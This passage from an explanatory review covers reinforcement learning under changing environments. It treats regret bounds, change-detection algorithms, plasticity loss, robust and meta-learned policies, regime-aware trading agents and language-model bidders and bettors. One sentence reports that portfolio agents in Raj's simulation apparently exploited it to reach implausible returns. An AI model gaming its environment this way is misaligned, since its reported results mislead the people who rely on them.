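The total error is smallest where its slope is zero, at $W = 5{,}000^{2/3} \approx 292$. If the drift becomes eight times faster, the best window shrinks to a quarter of that, about 73 steps, and the smallest possible error doubles. So an agent does worse in a fast-changing market even with the best window, and it has to know the speed of the drift to choose that window.

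### The lowest regret anyone can guarantee

Theorists turn this trade-off into a limit on performance. Write $f_t(\pi)$ for the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in round $t$, where a round can be one auction or a whole game. Dynamic regret over $T$ rounds compares the policies the agent used, $\pi_t$, with the best policy for each round:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\max_{\pi} f_t(\pi) - f_t(\pi_t)\right]$$

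Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, measure how much the environment changes in two ways. $L$ is the number of regimes. The variation budget $\Delta$ adds up the largest change in any policy's expected reward from each round to the next:

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_{\pi}\,\left|f_{t+1}(\pi) - f_t(\pi)\right|$$

Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, no algorithm can guarantee a dynamic regret below

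$$\min\left\{\sqrt{LT},\;\; \Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3} + \sqrt{T}\right\}$$

The $\sqrt{LT}$ regret comes from restarting. An agent told when each change happens could start a fresh learner each time. In a fixed environment a good learner's regret over $n$ rounds is about $\sqrt{n}$, so $L$ regimes of $T/L$ rounds each give $L\sqrt{T/L} = \sqrt{LT}$. The $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ regret comes from using a window. At the best window length, the error in each round grows with the cube root of the drift per round, $\Delta/T$, so over $T$ rounds it adds up to $T(\Delta/T)^{1/3} = \Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

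Over a million rounds with rewards between 0 and 1, $\sqrt{LT}$ gives a regret of about 3,200 for ten very different regimes, or 0.3 per cent of the maximum reward. If the environment instead drifts in every round, then $L = T$ and $\sqrt{LT}$ gives a million, which is useless because regret can't exceed a million anyway. But if the drift adds up to only 1, the other expression gives about 11,000.

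In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) prove the first lower bound on worst-case regret for environments with several states and abrupt changes. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode, $N$ changes and $T$ episodes, this regret grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{SAH^3NT}$. Quadrupling the number of changes therefore doubles the bound. Doubling the length of an episode nearly triples the bound but only doubles the most an agent can earn.

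### MASTER and its two tests

Restarting on a fixed schedule can't reach $\sqrt{LT}$. Wei and Luo note that fixed schedules and fixed windows achieve at best $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, about 21,500 in the example with ten regimes, and that setting them requires knowing in advance how much the environment will change. They designed an algorithm called MASTER to work without that knowledge.

MASTER runs several copies of an ordinary learner. A learner that settled on a good policy long ago rarely tries the others, so it won't detect when a policy that used to be poor becomes the best. A new copy starts without that history and can find it. The algorithm divides time into blocks and randomly schedules many short copies and a few long ones within each block. A block of 1,024 rounds contains on average 16 copies that last 4 rounds and 2 that last 256, and always one that lasts the whole block. When copies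 overlap, the shortest one chooses the action and the others pause.

Each copy also produces an optimistic estimate, a number that should be at least as high as the best policy's reward as long as nothing changes. MASTER restarts everything in either of two cases:

- A copy has earned, on average, clearly more than the lowest optimistic estimate so far. Some policy must have improved.
- The optimistic estimates have exceeded the actual rewards by more than ordinary learning would explain. The policies in use have probably become worse.

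Wei and Luo concluded that MASTER, starting from any learner that meets some mild conditions, achieves the lowest possible regret in most of the settings they studied.

### Could the tests ever trigger a restart?

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, put numbers into the tests. The more sensitive one restarts the algorithm when the average gap between estimates and rewards exceeds a threshold of at least

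$$\frac{18\,(\log_2 T + 1)\,\ln T}{\sqrt{T}}$$

At $T = 100{,}000$ this threshold is 11.5. Rewards and estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 and no change could trigger a restart. The other test's threshold is three times as high. The more sensitive test can work only in runs of more than about 80 million rounds, and both tests can work only in runs of at least 1.24 billion. With the settings Wei and Luo propose for a choice between two actions, the figure is 143 billion.

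The regret guarantee has the same problem. It exceeds $T$, the most any agent could lose, until $T$ passes $4 \times 10^{14}$. An agent making a thousand decisions per second would need more than 12,000 years to make that many.

Simulations confirmed the calculation. The agents chose among five actions for 100,000 steps while the rewards changed about 100 times on average. In a hard version, the worst action became the best by a margin of at most 0.05.

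| Method | Changes declared, ordinary version | Changes declared, hard version |
|---|---|---|
| MASTER | 0 | 0 |
| Change detector with forced trials of all actions | 54 | 21 |
| Change detector without forced trials | 58 | 37 |

In the ordinary version, MASTER's regret was close to that of a learner that restarted at random in 5 per cent of steps. The detectors also missed many changes but had lower regret.

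In their 2026 work on DARLING, Gerogiannis and colleagues also report an error in the proof of MASTER's regret guarantee. At one step, Wei and Luo assume an event that changes the probability of a copy starting at a given moment, but then use the original probability. Gerogiannis and colleagues know of no way to repair this. The guarantee therefore no longer has a valid proof, though MASTER's regret may still be as low as Wei and Luo believed. The error doesn't affect the lower limit on regret.

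### Monitoring rewards and transitions directly

Detection Augmented Learning, or DAL, is a simpler design. An ordinary learner runs until a detector finds a shift in the average reward of some action, then restarts from scratch. To detect changes in actions the learner rarely chooses, DAL schedules occasional trials of a small set of actions. If rewards depend linearly on ten features, ten well-chosen actions are enough, because any change in the rewards must affect the reward of at least one of those actions. DAL's regret provably grows at close to the best possible rate if changes are large enough to detect and far enough apart.

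The scheduled trials may matter less in practice than in the proof. With ten test actions and a run of 50,000 steps, the recommended formula puts about 166,000 steps between the first two rounds of trials, which is longer than the run. In the experiments with a finite set of actions, the detector also monitored the learner's own choices, which probably explain much of its success. This would fit the 2024 simulations, where the detector without forced trials found more changes.

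DAL also works well under slow drift, although its proof covers only abrupt changes. Gerogiannis and colleagues compared it with an algorithm that gradually reduces the weight of old data and was given the true amount of drift. At the slowest drift, the weighting algorithm had 7.3 times DAL's regret in one type of problem and 3.4 times in another. As the drift became faster, the weighting algorithm did better than DAL in two of the three types of problem and nearly matched it in the third. When drift is slow, the problem barely changes in the time a learner needs to learn it, so reducing the weight of old data wastes useful information. DAL does worse under fast drift because its estimates become wrong before its detector has enough evidence to trigger a restart.

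The researchers also report consistent gains on nine real datasets, including two of stock prices. In one of the stock datasets, the agent chose among the 50 most volatile stocks over 2,000 steps. Its choices couldn't affect the recorded prices, so the stock tests leave out the price impact and crowding that a trader would face.

DARLING extends the idea to environments with many states by setting aside whole episodes for random actions and monitoring both where each action leads and what reward it brings. It collected more reward than the methods it was compared with on ten simulated benchmarks with abrupt changes, in some runs with more than 600 changes over 50,000 episodes. Its guarantee holds only if random actions reach every state reasonably often. In a corridor of 20 rooms, each with one door leading onward and one leading back to the start, random choices reach the end about once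 in a million attempts, so a change behind the last door would go unnoticed for a very long time.

### One small change, recalculated everywhere

Even an agent that knows exactly what has changed may have a lot of work to do. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, consider an already solved environment where a single action in a single state becomes more likely to lead to one place and less likely to lead to another. The agent only has to keep a roughly correct value for the starting state, not write out a new plan for every situation.

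In the worst case, relearning takes time almost proportional to $S \times A \times H$ per change, averaged over a long series of changes, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps. With a million states, ten actions and a hundred steps, that is about a billion operations per change. This result assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture that no method can solve certain logic puzzles much faster than trying every combination.

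If the conjecture is true, finding a set in one long list that contains a set from another takes almost as long as comparing every pair. Papadimitriou and Peng's proof turns this search into a problem of updating values. In their environment, the agent picks a set from the first list, and one of its elements is then drawn at random. The agent earns a reward if that element belongs to the current set from the second list, so its best value is highest when some set in the first list contains the current set. They step through the second list by changing a few transitions at a time. A fast way to update the value would therefore also be a fast way to find a set that contains another.

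Adding a new action is much easier. The work required depends on the number of steps and the desired accuracy, not the number of states. A new action can raise the best attainable value but never lower it, while changing an existing action can do either.

Papadimitriou and Peng's theorem rules out a general method that handles every small change with a small computation. They suggest that restarting may be preferable to updating, but the theorem doesn't reduce the computation a restart needs, and many real changes may be far easier to handle than the worst case.

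### Repairs short of a full restart

A full restart throws away knowledge that may still be correct. In *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025) modified a version of Q-learning that restarts on a schedule. At each restart, the original algorithm raises every action value to the highest possible return, so every action looks worth trying again. In a five-step task with rewards of at most 1, the values at the first step all rise to 5.

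A partial restart raises each learned value only by the most the true value could have changed under the variation budget. If that maximum is 0.3, an action with a learned value of 0.4 rises to 0.7, and the agent needn't spend time trying it when another action was recently worth 2. An adaptive restart happens only when restarting should earn more than carrying on. Suppose the agent now earns 60 per period, but earned 20 while it was first learning and 100 at its best. With $n$ periods left, carrying on should earn $60n$ and restarting $20 + 100(n-1)$, so restarting is better if more than two periods remain.

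Together, the two changes reduced dynamic regret by 74 per cent in a small random environment and by 45 per cent in a task modelled on a combination lock, where rewards are rare and the dynamics change abruptly. A third method, which uses a different learner and adjusts only the values connected with surprising experience, reduced regret by 91 per cent in the lock task, but began to drift away from the best policy after thousands of episodes. The researchers ran each trial only five times. Partial restarts also require a variation budget that few operators would know, and the adaptive rule misses any change that doesn't lower the agent's reward, so it would not have helped the bidder in the opening section whose slot doubled in value.

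In a method called MORPHIN, de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo (2026), in *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*, keep every learned value and change how the agent learns. When a relative of the cumulative-sum test finds a shift in rewards, the agent goes back to trying actions at random and then gradually stops. Its learning rate also depends on how wrong its last prediction was:

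$$\alpha^* = \alpha + \frac{\alpha_{\max} - \alpha}{1 + e^{-(|\text{error}| - k)}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, $k = 5$ and a maximum of, say, 0.9, the rate is close to 0.1 for small errors, 0.5 for an error of 5 and almost 0.9 for an error of 10.

In a test on a 9 by 9 grid, the goal moved to the opposite corner every 300 episodes. MORPHIN relearned the task within 136 to 175 episodes on average after each move. Ordinary Q-learning needed 1.7 times as many steps overall and stopped finding the goal reliably after the second move. The comparison somewhat overstates MORPHIN's advantage, because the ordinary agent's random exploration faded out early and never resumed. In a traffic-light simulation, MORPHIN recovered quickly when traffic increased but failed to detect a later decrease, because the new rewards were within the range it had already seen.

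Agents with neural networks often store past experience and train on it repeatedly, a technique called experience replay. Many replay the most surprising experiences most often. This backfires after a change, because old experiences look surprising when they are out of date. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead lower an old experience's priority the more the estimated value of its action has changed, in *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments*. An experience keeps its full priority of 1 if the value hasn't changed, while a change of 2 units reduces the priority to 0.24.

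In one study, the friction and joint damping of four simulated bodies changed halfway through training. The study's own replay method earned 11.5 per cent more reward than the best rival form of replay. When the change was twice as large as usual, a simulated cheetah averaged a score of 9,856 soon afterwards, compared with 8,044 for the best rival and 5,204 for the standard method of replaying surprising experiences. Without any change, all the methods did about equally well. Each test included only one change, so the results don't show what happens when old conditions return.

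### Forgetting the old and failing to learn the new

When earlier conditions return, an agent benefits from having kept what it knew about them. Neural networks are bad at this because they use the same parameters in many situations, unlike a table, which has a separate entry for each state and action. Training a network on new data can therefore destroy what it learned from old data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

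Suppose a bidder's network predicts the value of a slot as $c + h$ on holidays and $c + o$ on ordinary days, with all three parameters starting at zero. If training splits each correction equally between the two parameters in use, training on holidays worth 10 sets $c$ and $h$ to 5 each. The bidder then trains on ordinary days worth 1. Its first prediction is 5, which is 4 too high, so training subtracts 2 from both $c$ and $o$. This lowers the holiday prediction from 10 to 8, even though the bidder has not trained on any more holidays.

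One remedy is to keep a separate set of values for each regime and switch between them, but this takes more memory. MORPHIN uses only one table. After the goal had moved several times, that table still held high values for both corners, whereas the ordinary agent's table held them only for the latest one. This is encouraging, but it is limited evidence about neural networks, since de la Rosa and colleagues haven't yet tried their method on one.

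A network can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One cause is inactive units. Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If training pushes a unit's input below zero in every situation, the unit no longer affects the network's output, and training no longer adjusts it.

Dohare and colleagues made the problem widely known with a 2024 paper in *Nature*, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged ant learned to walk using PPO, a standard algorithm, while the friction between its feet and the floor changed every two million steps. The ant coped well at first, but its performance declined as the changes continued. The network had become worse at adapting, since the later friction levels came from the same range as the earlier ones and were no harder.

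The proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing a small share of the least useful units with new random ones. It protects the new units from replacement until they have had time to become useful. Combined with a mild penalty on large parameters, it kept the ant walking well through the changes.

Later studies support the diagnosis but make it harder to choose a remedy. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle and colleagues (2024) found that plasticity loss has several independent causes, so fixing one is not enough. They got good results by combining two common techniques, rescaling the signals within each layer and penalizing large parameters. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) found that several remedies developed for other kinds of training failed with algorithms like PPO, and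 some did worse than no remedy. Methods that continually refresh the network or pull it back towards its starting state worked more consistently.

But refreshing a network also erases part of what it has learned. This hurts when old conditions return, as in the experiments with fast and slow successor features, but matters less when a market's rules have changed permanently. If a detector signals only that something has changed, the agent can't use it to distinguish these cases.

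## Can a policy be trained in advance for changes it has not met?

A detector responds only after a change has begun to hurt performance, and the agent must then learn what to do. Engineers can instead try to prepare a policy for changes during training, when mistakes do little harm. A robust policy acts acceptably in many environments without identifying which one it is in. An adaptive policy infers its environment from recent experience and adjusts its behaviour accordingly.

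### A floor that may be icy

Suppose a delivery robot can run or shuffle across a floor that is firm or icy. Each minute it earns points for distance covered and loses points for damage when it falls.

| Gait | Firm floor | Icy floor |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 10 | −8 |
| Shuffle | 3 | 3 |

If 80 per cent of floors are firm, running has the best average, 6.4 points a minute. Shuffling is the robust choice because its worst result is 3 points a minute, compared with −8 for running. The table gives the total score for a ten-minute trip, assuming that one minute of either gait gives the robot enough evidence to know which floor it is on.

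| Policy | Firm floor | Icy floor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run throughout | 100 | −80 | 64 |
| Shuffle throughout | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Run for a minute, then choose | 100 | 19 | 83.8 |
| Shuffle for a minute, then choose | 93 | 30 | 80.4 |
| Know the floor from the start | 100 | 30 | 86 |

Because the adaptive robot does not know the floor at the start, it loses 2.2 points on average if it begins by running and 5.6 if it begins by shuffling. Beginning by shuffling is still attractive, because it never scores less than shuffling throughout and gains 63 points on firm floors. But adapting helps only if the floor stays the same for long enough. If the floor changed at random every minute, the robot's knowledge would always be out of date, and running throughout would have the best average score.

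### Planning for the worst case

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single dynamics $p$ with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of dynamics that might occur, called the uncertainty set. The aim is to find the policy whose worst result over that set is best:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}}\; V^{\pi}_{p}(s)$$

Spooner and Savani's market maker faced a problem of this form, with the training adversary doing the minimizing. When the set is simple enough, a computer can solve the problem without an adversary by calculating the worst case one step at a time:

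$$V(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \right]$$

This works if the set allows a separate worst case for every state and action, a condition called rectangularity. This condition can make the policy too pessimistic. A real floor might be slippery everywhere or sticky everywhere, but the calculated worst case may be a floor that is slippery wherever the robot needs grip and sticky wherever it needs to slide.

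The size of the set determines how much ordinary performance the policy gives up. Suppose a bidder can earn 0.6 points per step on an established exchange or 1 point on a new one. The new exchange might fail, in which case the bidder would lose its whole budget and earn nothing from then on. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the established exchange is worth 60 points. The designer must choose the largest probability of failure per step that the policy should allow for.

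| Largest failure probability allowed for | Worst-case value of the new exchange | Robust choice | Value if the new exchange never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | New | 100 |
| 0.5% | 66.9 | New | 100 |
| 1% | 50.3 | Established | 60 |
| 5% | 16.8 | Established | 60 |

If the designer allows for a probability above about 0.67 per cent, the bidder stays with the established exchange, and it gets 40 points fewer than it would have on the new one if the new one turns out to be sound. A smaller set avoids this loss but guarantees nothing about probabilities outside it. A designer who allowed for 0.5 per cent would send the bidder to the new exchange, where it would get only about 34 points if the true probability were 2 per cent. Past data can't determine how large the set should be when the change has never happened.

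### Training on random variations

Domain randomization is a simpler way to prepare a policy for many environments. In each training run, the simulator draws new values for quantities such as friction and weight from a distribution $D$. The policy then learns to do well on average, not in the worst case:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim D}\left[V^{\pi}_{p}(s)\right]$$

The result depends on how often each environment appears in training. On the icy floor, a policy without memory learns to run if more than 61 per cent of the training floors are firm, and to shuffle if fewer are. A robust policy shuffles however rare the ice is, as long as its set includes icy floors. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) point out in *RMA* that randomization can also make a policy overcautious in practice, because a single way of moving has to work everywhere.

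The same training affects a policy with memory differently. If the floor changes between runs but stays the same within each run, the policy can earn more by working out the current floor.

### Learning to adapt

Meta-reinforcement learning trains a policy to adapt by making adaptation part of the task. A common version works like this:

1. Draw an environment from a large family without telling the policy which one it is.
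2. Let the policy make several attempts, and keep a record of what it observed, did and earned.
3. Add up the rewards from all the attempts.
4. Adjust the policy's parameters to raise this total, then start again with a new environment and an empty record.

A policy can gain by using an early attempt to gather information, because later attempts count too. Engineers freeze the policy's parameters after training, but it can still adapt because its actions depend on the record as well as on the latest observation. This is called in-context adaptation. Run and Ding write such a policy as $\pi_\theta(a \mid o, C)$, where $a$ is the action, $o$ is the observation, $\theta$ is the fixed parameters, and $C$ is the changing context that holds the record.

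Training rewards the policy for behaving as if it updated probabilities. Suppose the robot's foot slips on 10 per cent of steps on a firm floor and 60 per cent on ice, and the initial probability of ice is 20 per cent. One slip raises this to $0.2 \times 0.6 / (0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1) = 60$ per cent, and a second slip raises it to 90 per cent. Nobody programs this calculation into the policy, and the network may compute something quite different that has a similar effect.

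### Walking robots

In 2021, Kumar and colleagues introduced Rapid Motor Adaptation, a method that enabled a four-legged robot to adapt within a fraction of a second. They trained the robot's policy entirely in simulation, in two stages. In the first, a small network compressed 17 facts about the environment, including friction and the weight of the robot's load, into eight numbers as input to the policy. They trained the network and the policy together with reinforcement learning.

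A real robot can't directly access those facts, so in the second stage another network learned to estimate the eight numbers from the last half-second of movement. For example, when a joint moves less than the policy commanded, the difference gives information about the load or the ground. This network trained on walks guided by its own estimates, so its data included the consequences of its mistakes. Its estimates didn't have to reveal the true friction or weight, as long as they led to the right movements.

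The robot's training had included no stairs, vegetation or sinking ground, but the trained robot walked over sand, mud and tall grass without failing. It succeeded in 70 per cent of trials down steps on a hiking trail and 80 per cent of trials across a pile of cement or pebbles. An earlier method needed four to eight minutes of walking data to adapt, during which a robot might fall and damage itself.

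Half a second is too short to learn how to control an unfamiliar body. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained one policy on many different randomly generated robots and gave it a memory of up to about 18 seconds. The policy keeps this memory after a fall, so it can use a failed attempt to improve the next one. The table shows how far different policies moved ten unfamiliar simulated robots towards a goal, on a scale from 0 to 1.

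| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Long memory, no practice | 0.96 |
| Long memory, five seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| Short memory, but told how each robot is built | 0.78 |
| Recurrent network with the same training as the long-memory policy | 0.37 |
| Separate policy trained for each robot | 0.99 |

The recurrent network also carries information from step to step, so its low score shows that varied training alone doesn't guarantee good adaptation. Tests on real robots included changes partway through a walk. One robot switched to walking when its wheels locked. Another with a locked knee continued on its other three legs, although training had included no locked knees.

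### Improving opponents and unfamiliar rules

Al-Shedivat and colleagues applied meta-learning to changing opponents in 2018. Their simulated wrestlers, with four, six or eight legs, tried to push each other out of a ring over several rounds. In each new round, the opponent was a version with more training. The wrestlers changed their parameters after each round instead of relying only on memory. Meta-training optimized the starting parameters and step sizes so that a few updates against the current opponent would prepare a wrestler for the next one.

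With only a few bouts per round to learn from, these wrestlers adapted better than ones that used ordinary continued training. But their opponents' improvement came from self-play, and the wrestlers had practised against similar opponents. The result doesn't show that they could cope with a rival that searched for their weaknesses, as KataGo's attackers did.

DeepMind's AdA (2023) applied in-context adaptation to a much larger range of tasks. AdA learned in a simulated three-dimensional world where each task had its own rules, some of them hidden. For example, it might have to discover that two objects turn into a third when they touch. It improved on new tasks over a few minutes of trial and error, about as fast as human players. *METTA* (2026) reported adaptation to families of simulated tasks absent from training.

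The rules AdA faced changed from task to task but stayed the same across its attempts at any one task, so everything in its memory remained true until the task ended. Run and Ding stress that success in such tests doesn't show what a policy will do when the rules change partway through a task and its memory holds evidence from both before and after the change.

### When old evidence misleads

Stale context is evidence from an old regime that still influences a policy after the regime has ended. It can do a lot of damage. Suppose the slipping robot calculates the probability of ice correctly but assumes that the floor never changes. It walks on a firm floor, which then freezes.

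| Steps on the firm floor before it freezes | Further steps until ice seems more likely than not |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 17 |
| 200 | about 150 |

Each step on firm ground adds evidence that later icy steps must outweigh, so the robot with more experience adapts more slowly. If it assumes a 1 per cent chance of a change at every step, it adapts after only five or six icy steps, however long it has been walking. But it also occasionally responds to a change that hasn't happened.

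Training only in environments that stay fixed does not reward a policy for learning the second way of reasoning. Run and Ding therefore recommend checking whether the training data contain cases where evidence stops being valid, and whether changing behaviour in those cases earns the policy more reward. Many different tasks are not enough if each training record covers only one, because the policy then learns to recognize a task but not to resolve a conflict between old and new evidence.

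Age alone doesn't make evidence useless. Run and Ding define the value of a piece of context $c$ by comparing the expected return with and without it:

$$\nu(c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q(s,a \mid C) - Q(s,a \mid C \setminus c)\,\right]$$

By this measure, a record of holiday prices may have negative value to a bidder in March and positive value the following December. Run and Ding therefore suggest testing each kind of memory twice, once where the agent should discard old evidence and once where it should recall it. They also suggest measuring recovery time, the number of steps after a change until the agent's average return reaches a chosen share of the best attainable.

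*RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025) tests whether a transformer network can recover after its environment changes. The network had to cross a grid without falling into holes. After 30 episodes, the researchers changed the holes, start, goal and grid size without explicitly signaling the change to the network. Averaged over 50 repetitions, performance dropped at the change and then returned almost to its earlier level.

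The transformer relied mainly on recent experience, which suits a permanent change of map. The test didn't bring an old map back, so we can't tell whether the transformer would remember one. Recovery may also be slow. *When Context Sticks* (2026) studied transformers on prediction tasks where misleading examples came before correct ones. Even a few misleading examples could make predictions significantly worse, and how well a transformer recovered depended on the order of its training tasks.

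### Trading policies that estimate the regime

A trader can give a policy an explicit estimate of the current regime instead of leaving the policy to infer it. Moret and Lillo (2026), in *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow*, tried this with a simulated market maker. Raj (2025), in *Adaptive and Regime-Aware RL for Portfolio Optimization*, used simulated portfolios. Macrì, Jaimungal and Lillo (2026), in *Deep reinforcement learning for optimal trading with partial information*, used simulated prices, then one day of real prices. The units differ between rows of the table, so results are comparable only within a row.

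| Test | Prices | Regimes | Without explicit regime estimates | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moret and Lillo | Simulated | Simulated | −39% of calm-market profit | 37% of calm-market profit |
| Raj | Simulated from real annual returns | Simulated | 4.91 dollars | $10^{12}$ to $2 \times 10^{15}$ dollars |
| Macrì and colleagues, simulation | Simulated | Simulated | 8.69 to 15.70 | 25.65 |
| Macrì and colleagues, market data | Real | Estimated from prices | −0.64 to −0.15 | 1.30 |

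Moret and Lillo first trained a market maker in a market where buy and sell orders were equally likely. They then let the share of buy orders vary between 20 and 80 per cent, with each regime lasting about 60 orders on average. When buyers dominated, they kept accepting the market maker's offers to sell, so it owed more and more of the asset while the price rose. It repeatedly reached its limit of eight units and went from making a profit on average to making a loss.

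A second market maker trained under changing regimes and stayed profitable. It received an estimate of the current balance of orders and a measure of how close its own orders were to the front of the queue. It also had twice as many training episodes and gave more weight to later rewards, so the comparison doesn't show how much the regime estimate contributed. A stronger penalty for holding a large position also reduced the losses of a market maker trained in the balanced market, so part of the loss could be avoided without inferring the regime.

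The second market maker also coped with some changes it hadn't met in training. It remained profitable on average when regimes lasted a quarter or four times as long as in training. When their typical length varied at random, its average profit was 6.1 per cent lower than under the training conditions. When successive regimes also tended to push in the same direction, it was 15.8 per cent lower.

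Moret and Lillo then gave the policy extra training that favoured the scenarios where it did worst. This raised average profit by about 14 per cent in the test with random lengths and 17 per cent in the one with related directions. Extra training on evenly chosen scenarios helped less, though this comparison rests on a single training run. By then the policy had been trained on both kinds of scenario, so the gain shows the value of preparing for a known kind of change. The simulated orders came from random processes, not from traders who could respond to the market maker's policy.

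Raj's results are weak evidence on whether regime estimates help. The only learning agent without them was trained with a different algorithm, which could explain its poor performance. In the same simulation, splitting the money equally between assets ended with 43 dollars, while the best agent ended with about two quadrillion. Growth on that scale suggests the agents exploited the simulation in ways no real market would allow. Raj acknowledges that simplifications in the simulation may have made the results too optimistic.

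The comparison by Macrì and colleagues is cleaner because their simulated traders used the same learning method and differed mainly in the information they received. Prices tended to return to a level of 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1, and the level sometimes switched. At a price of 0.95, a trader should buy if the level is 1.0 and sell if it is 0.9, so it can't choose correctly from the price alone.

| Information besides the current price and holdings | Average reward |
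|---|---|
| None | 8.82 |
| Forecast of the next price | 8.69 |
| Memory of a recurrent network | 15.70 |
| Estimated probability of each regime | 25.65 |
| True regime | 110.17 |

Estimated probabilities nearly tripled the reward, but the trader still earned less than a quarter of what it could have earned by knowing the regime. More history did not always improve the estimates. They were closest to the ideal calculation when the network was given about 20 past prices, and less accurate with 5 or 100. When the speed of return and the volatility also switched between regimes, the reward with estimated probabilities fell to 4.52. Macrì and colleagues trained the estimator using the simulation's true regimes, which traders cannot observe in real markets.

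For the test on real prices, Macrì and colleagues combined Intel shares with a fund of semiconductor stocks and used a statistical model to identify two regimes. The policies trained on several days of prices in August and September 2025 and then traded on 5 September. Only the policy with regime probabilities made a profit. Its average gain per step was 1.067 hundredths of a per cent with a standard error of 0.925, so chance could easily explain it. They estimate that a regime lasted about 5,000 seconds on average, so the 16,300-second test was long enough for only about three changes of regime. They call the experiment a proof of concept.

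## Do agents built on language models cope better with changing markets?

The simulated traders in the last examples had to infer a new regime from prices. An agent built on a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, can also use written information. If an exchange announces a switch to first-price auctions, the agent can read the notice, work out that it should now shade its bids, and rewrite its bidding code before the switch. It doesn't need experience of the new rule, because its training text covers how first-price auctions work. But many changes are unannounced, and an agent that works out the right strategy may still fail to carry it out.

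### Bidding after a tariff rise

In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026) simulated households that sold spare solar electricity to their neighbours. Every household could trade with the utility instead, which at first paid 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and charged 20. Any price in between was better for both neighbours. In each round, buyers and sellers named prices, and an auction matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices.

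A third of the bidders chose prices at random between the two tariffs. Another third used ε-greedy, a trial-and-error method that usually picks the price that has earned the most on average and sometimes tries a random one. The rest asked the language model GPT-5-mini for a price. Once the ε-greedy bidders had learned, they did about as well as the language-model bidders. The researchers then raised both tariffs by 7 cents, to 17 and 27 cents, and tested all the bidders without further training. The language-model bidders' results hardly changed, while the ε-greedy bidders did worse than the random ones.

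In a separate run with only ε-greedy bidders, the price had settled at about 16.5 cents. After the tariffs rose, a buyer who offers 16.5 cents gets nothing, because the utility pays sellers 17. The language model's prompt stated both tariffs in every round, along with the bidder's last ten prices and rewards. The random bidders also drew their prices from the new range. So only the ε-greedy bidders lacked information about the new tariffs, and they had no chance to relearn. Their initial learning had taken about 40 rounds.

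A better-designed learner would have chosen its bid as a percentage of the gap between the two tariffs instead of as a price in cents. Both tariffs rose by the same amount, so a bid 65 per cent of the way from the lower tariff to the higher one works equally well before and after the change, and the learner would have moved from 16.5 to 23.5 cents automatically. The experiment shows that a language model can use new numbers in its prompt without retraining, which is useful when no engineer foresaw the change, but it doesn't show that the model adapts better than a competent learner with the same information.

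The language-model bidders also changed the market themselves. When they were the only bidders, the price rose from about 14 cents to 18 over 100 rounds and was still rising at the end, although the equilibrium price was 15. Sellers kept asking for slightly more, and buyers kept accepting because the utility charged 20 cents.

### From good forecasts to profitable bets

Language models have become much better at forecasting. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best AI forecasters scored 0.26 points per question below a team of ten professionals, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points.

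To make money, a bettor also has to forecast more accurately than the odds imply, by enough to cover the bookmaker's margin. Suppose a football match is equally likely to have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. At fair odds, a winning bet would return twice the stake. With a margin of 5.3 per cent, it returns only about 1.90 times the stake, so a bettor has to be right almost 53 per cent of the time to break even.

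The size of the stakes matters too. The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956, gives the share of a bettor's money to stake so that it grows as fast as possible in the long run. If a winning bet earns a profit of $r$ per unit staked and has a probability $p$ of winning, the share is

$$f^* = \frac{rp - (1-p)}{r}$$

At even odds ($r = 1$) and a 55 per cent chance of winning, the bettor should stake 10 per cent. The table shows how a typical bettor fares over 200 such bets if the 55 per cent estimate is right, and if the true chance is only 50 per cent.

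| Stake on each bet | Final money if the estimate is right | Final money if the true chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (full Kelly) | 2.7 times the start | 0.37 times the start |
| 2.5% (a quarter of Kelly) | 1.5 times the start | 0.94 times the start |

An error of five percentage points turns fast growth into a loss of almost two thirds. Careful bettors therefore stake only a fraction of what the formula recommends, especially when conditions may have changed since they made their estimates.

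### A season of football bets

In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested language models as bettors on a replay of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. Each agent saw the day's matches and the bookmakers' final odds, and could bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or more or fewer than 2.5 goals. After each of the 120 matchdays, it received the results and new player statistics. It had match records back to 1993, player data back to 2008, and a computer for writing and running prediction programs, but no internet access. It had to bet every matchday, but could stake as little as a penny.

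Five models played the season five times each. All five lost money on average, and only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
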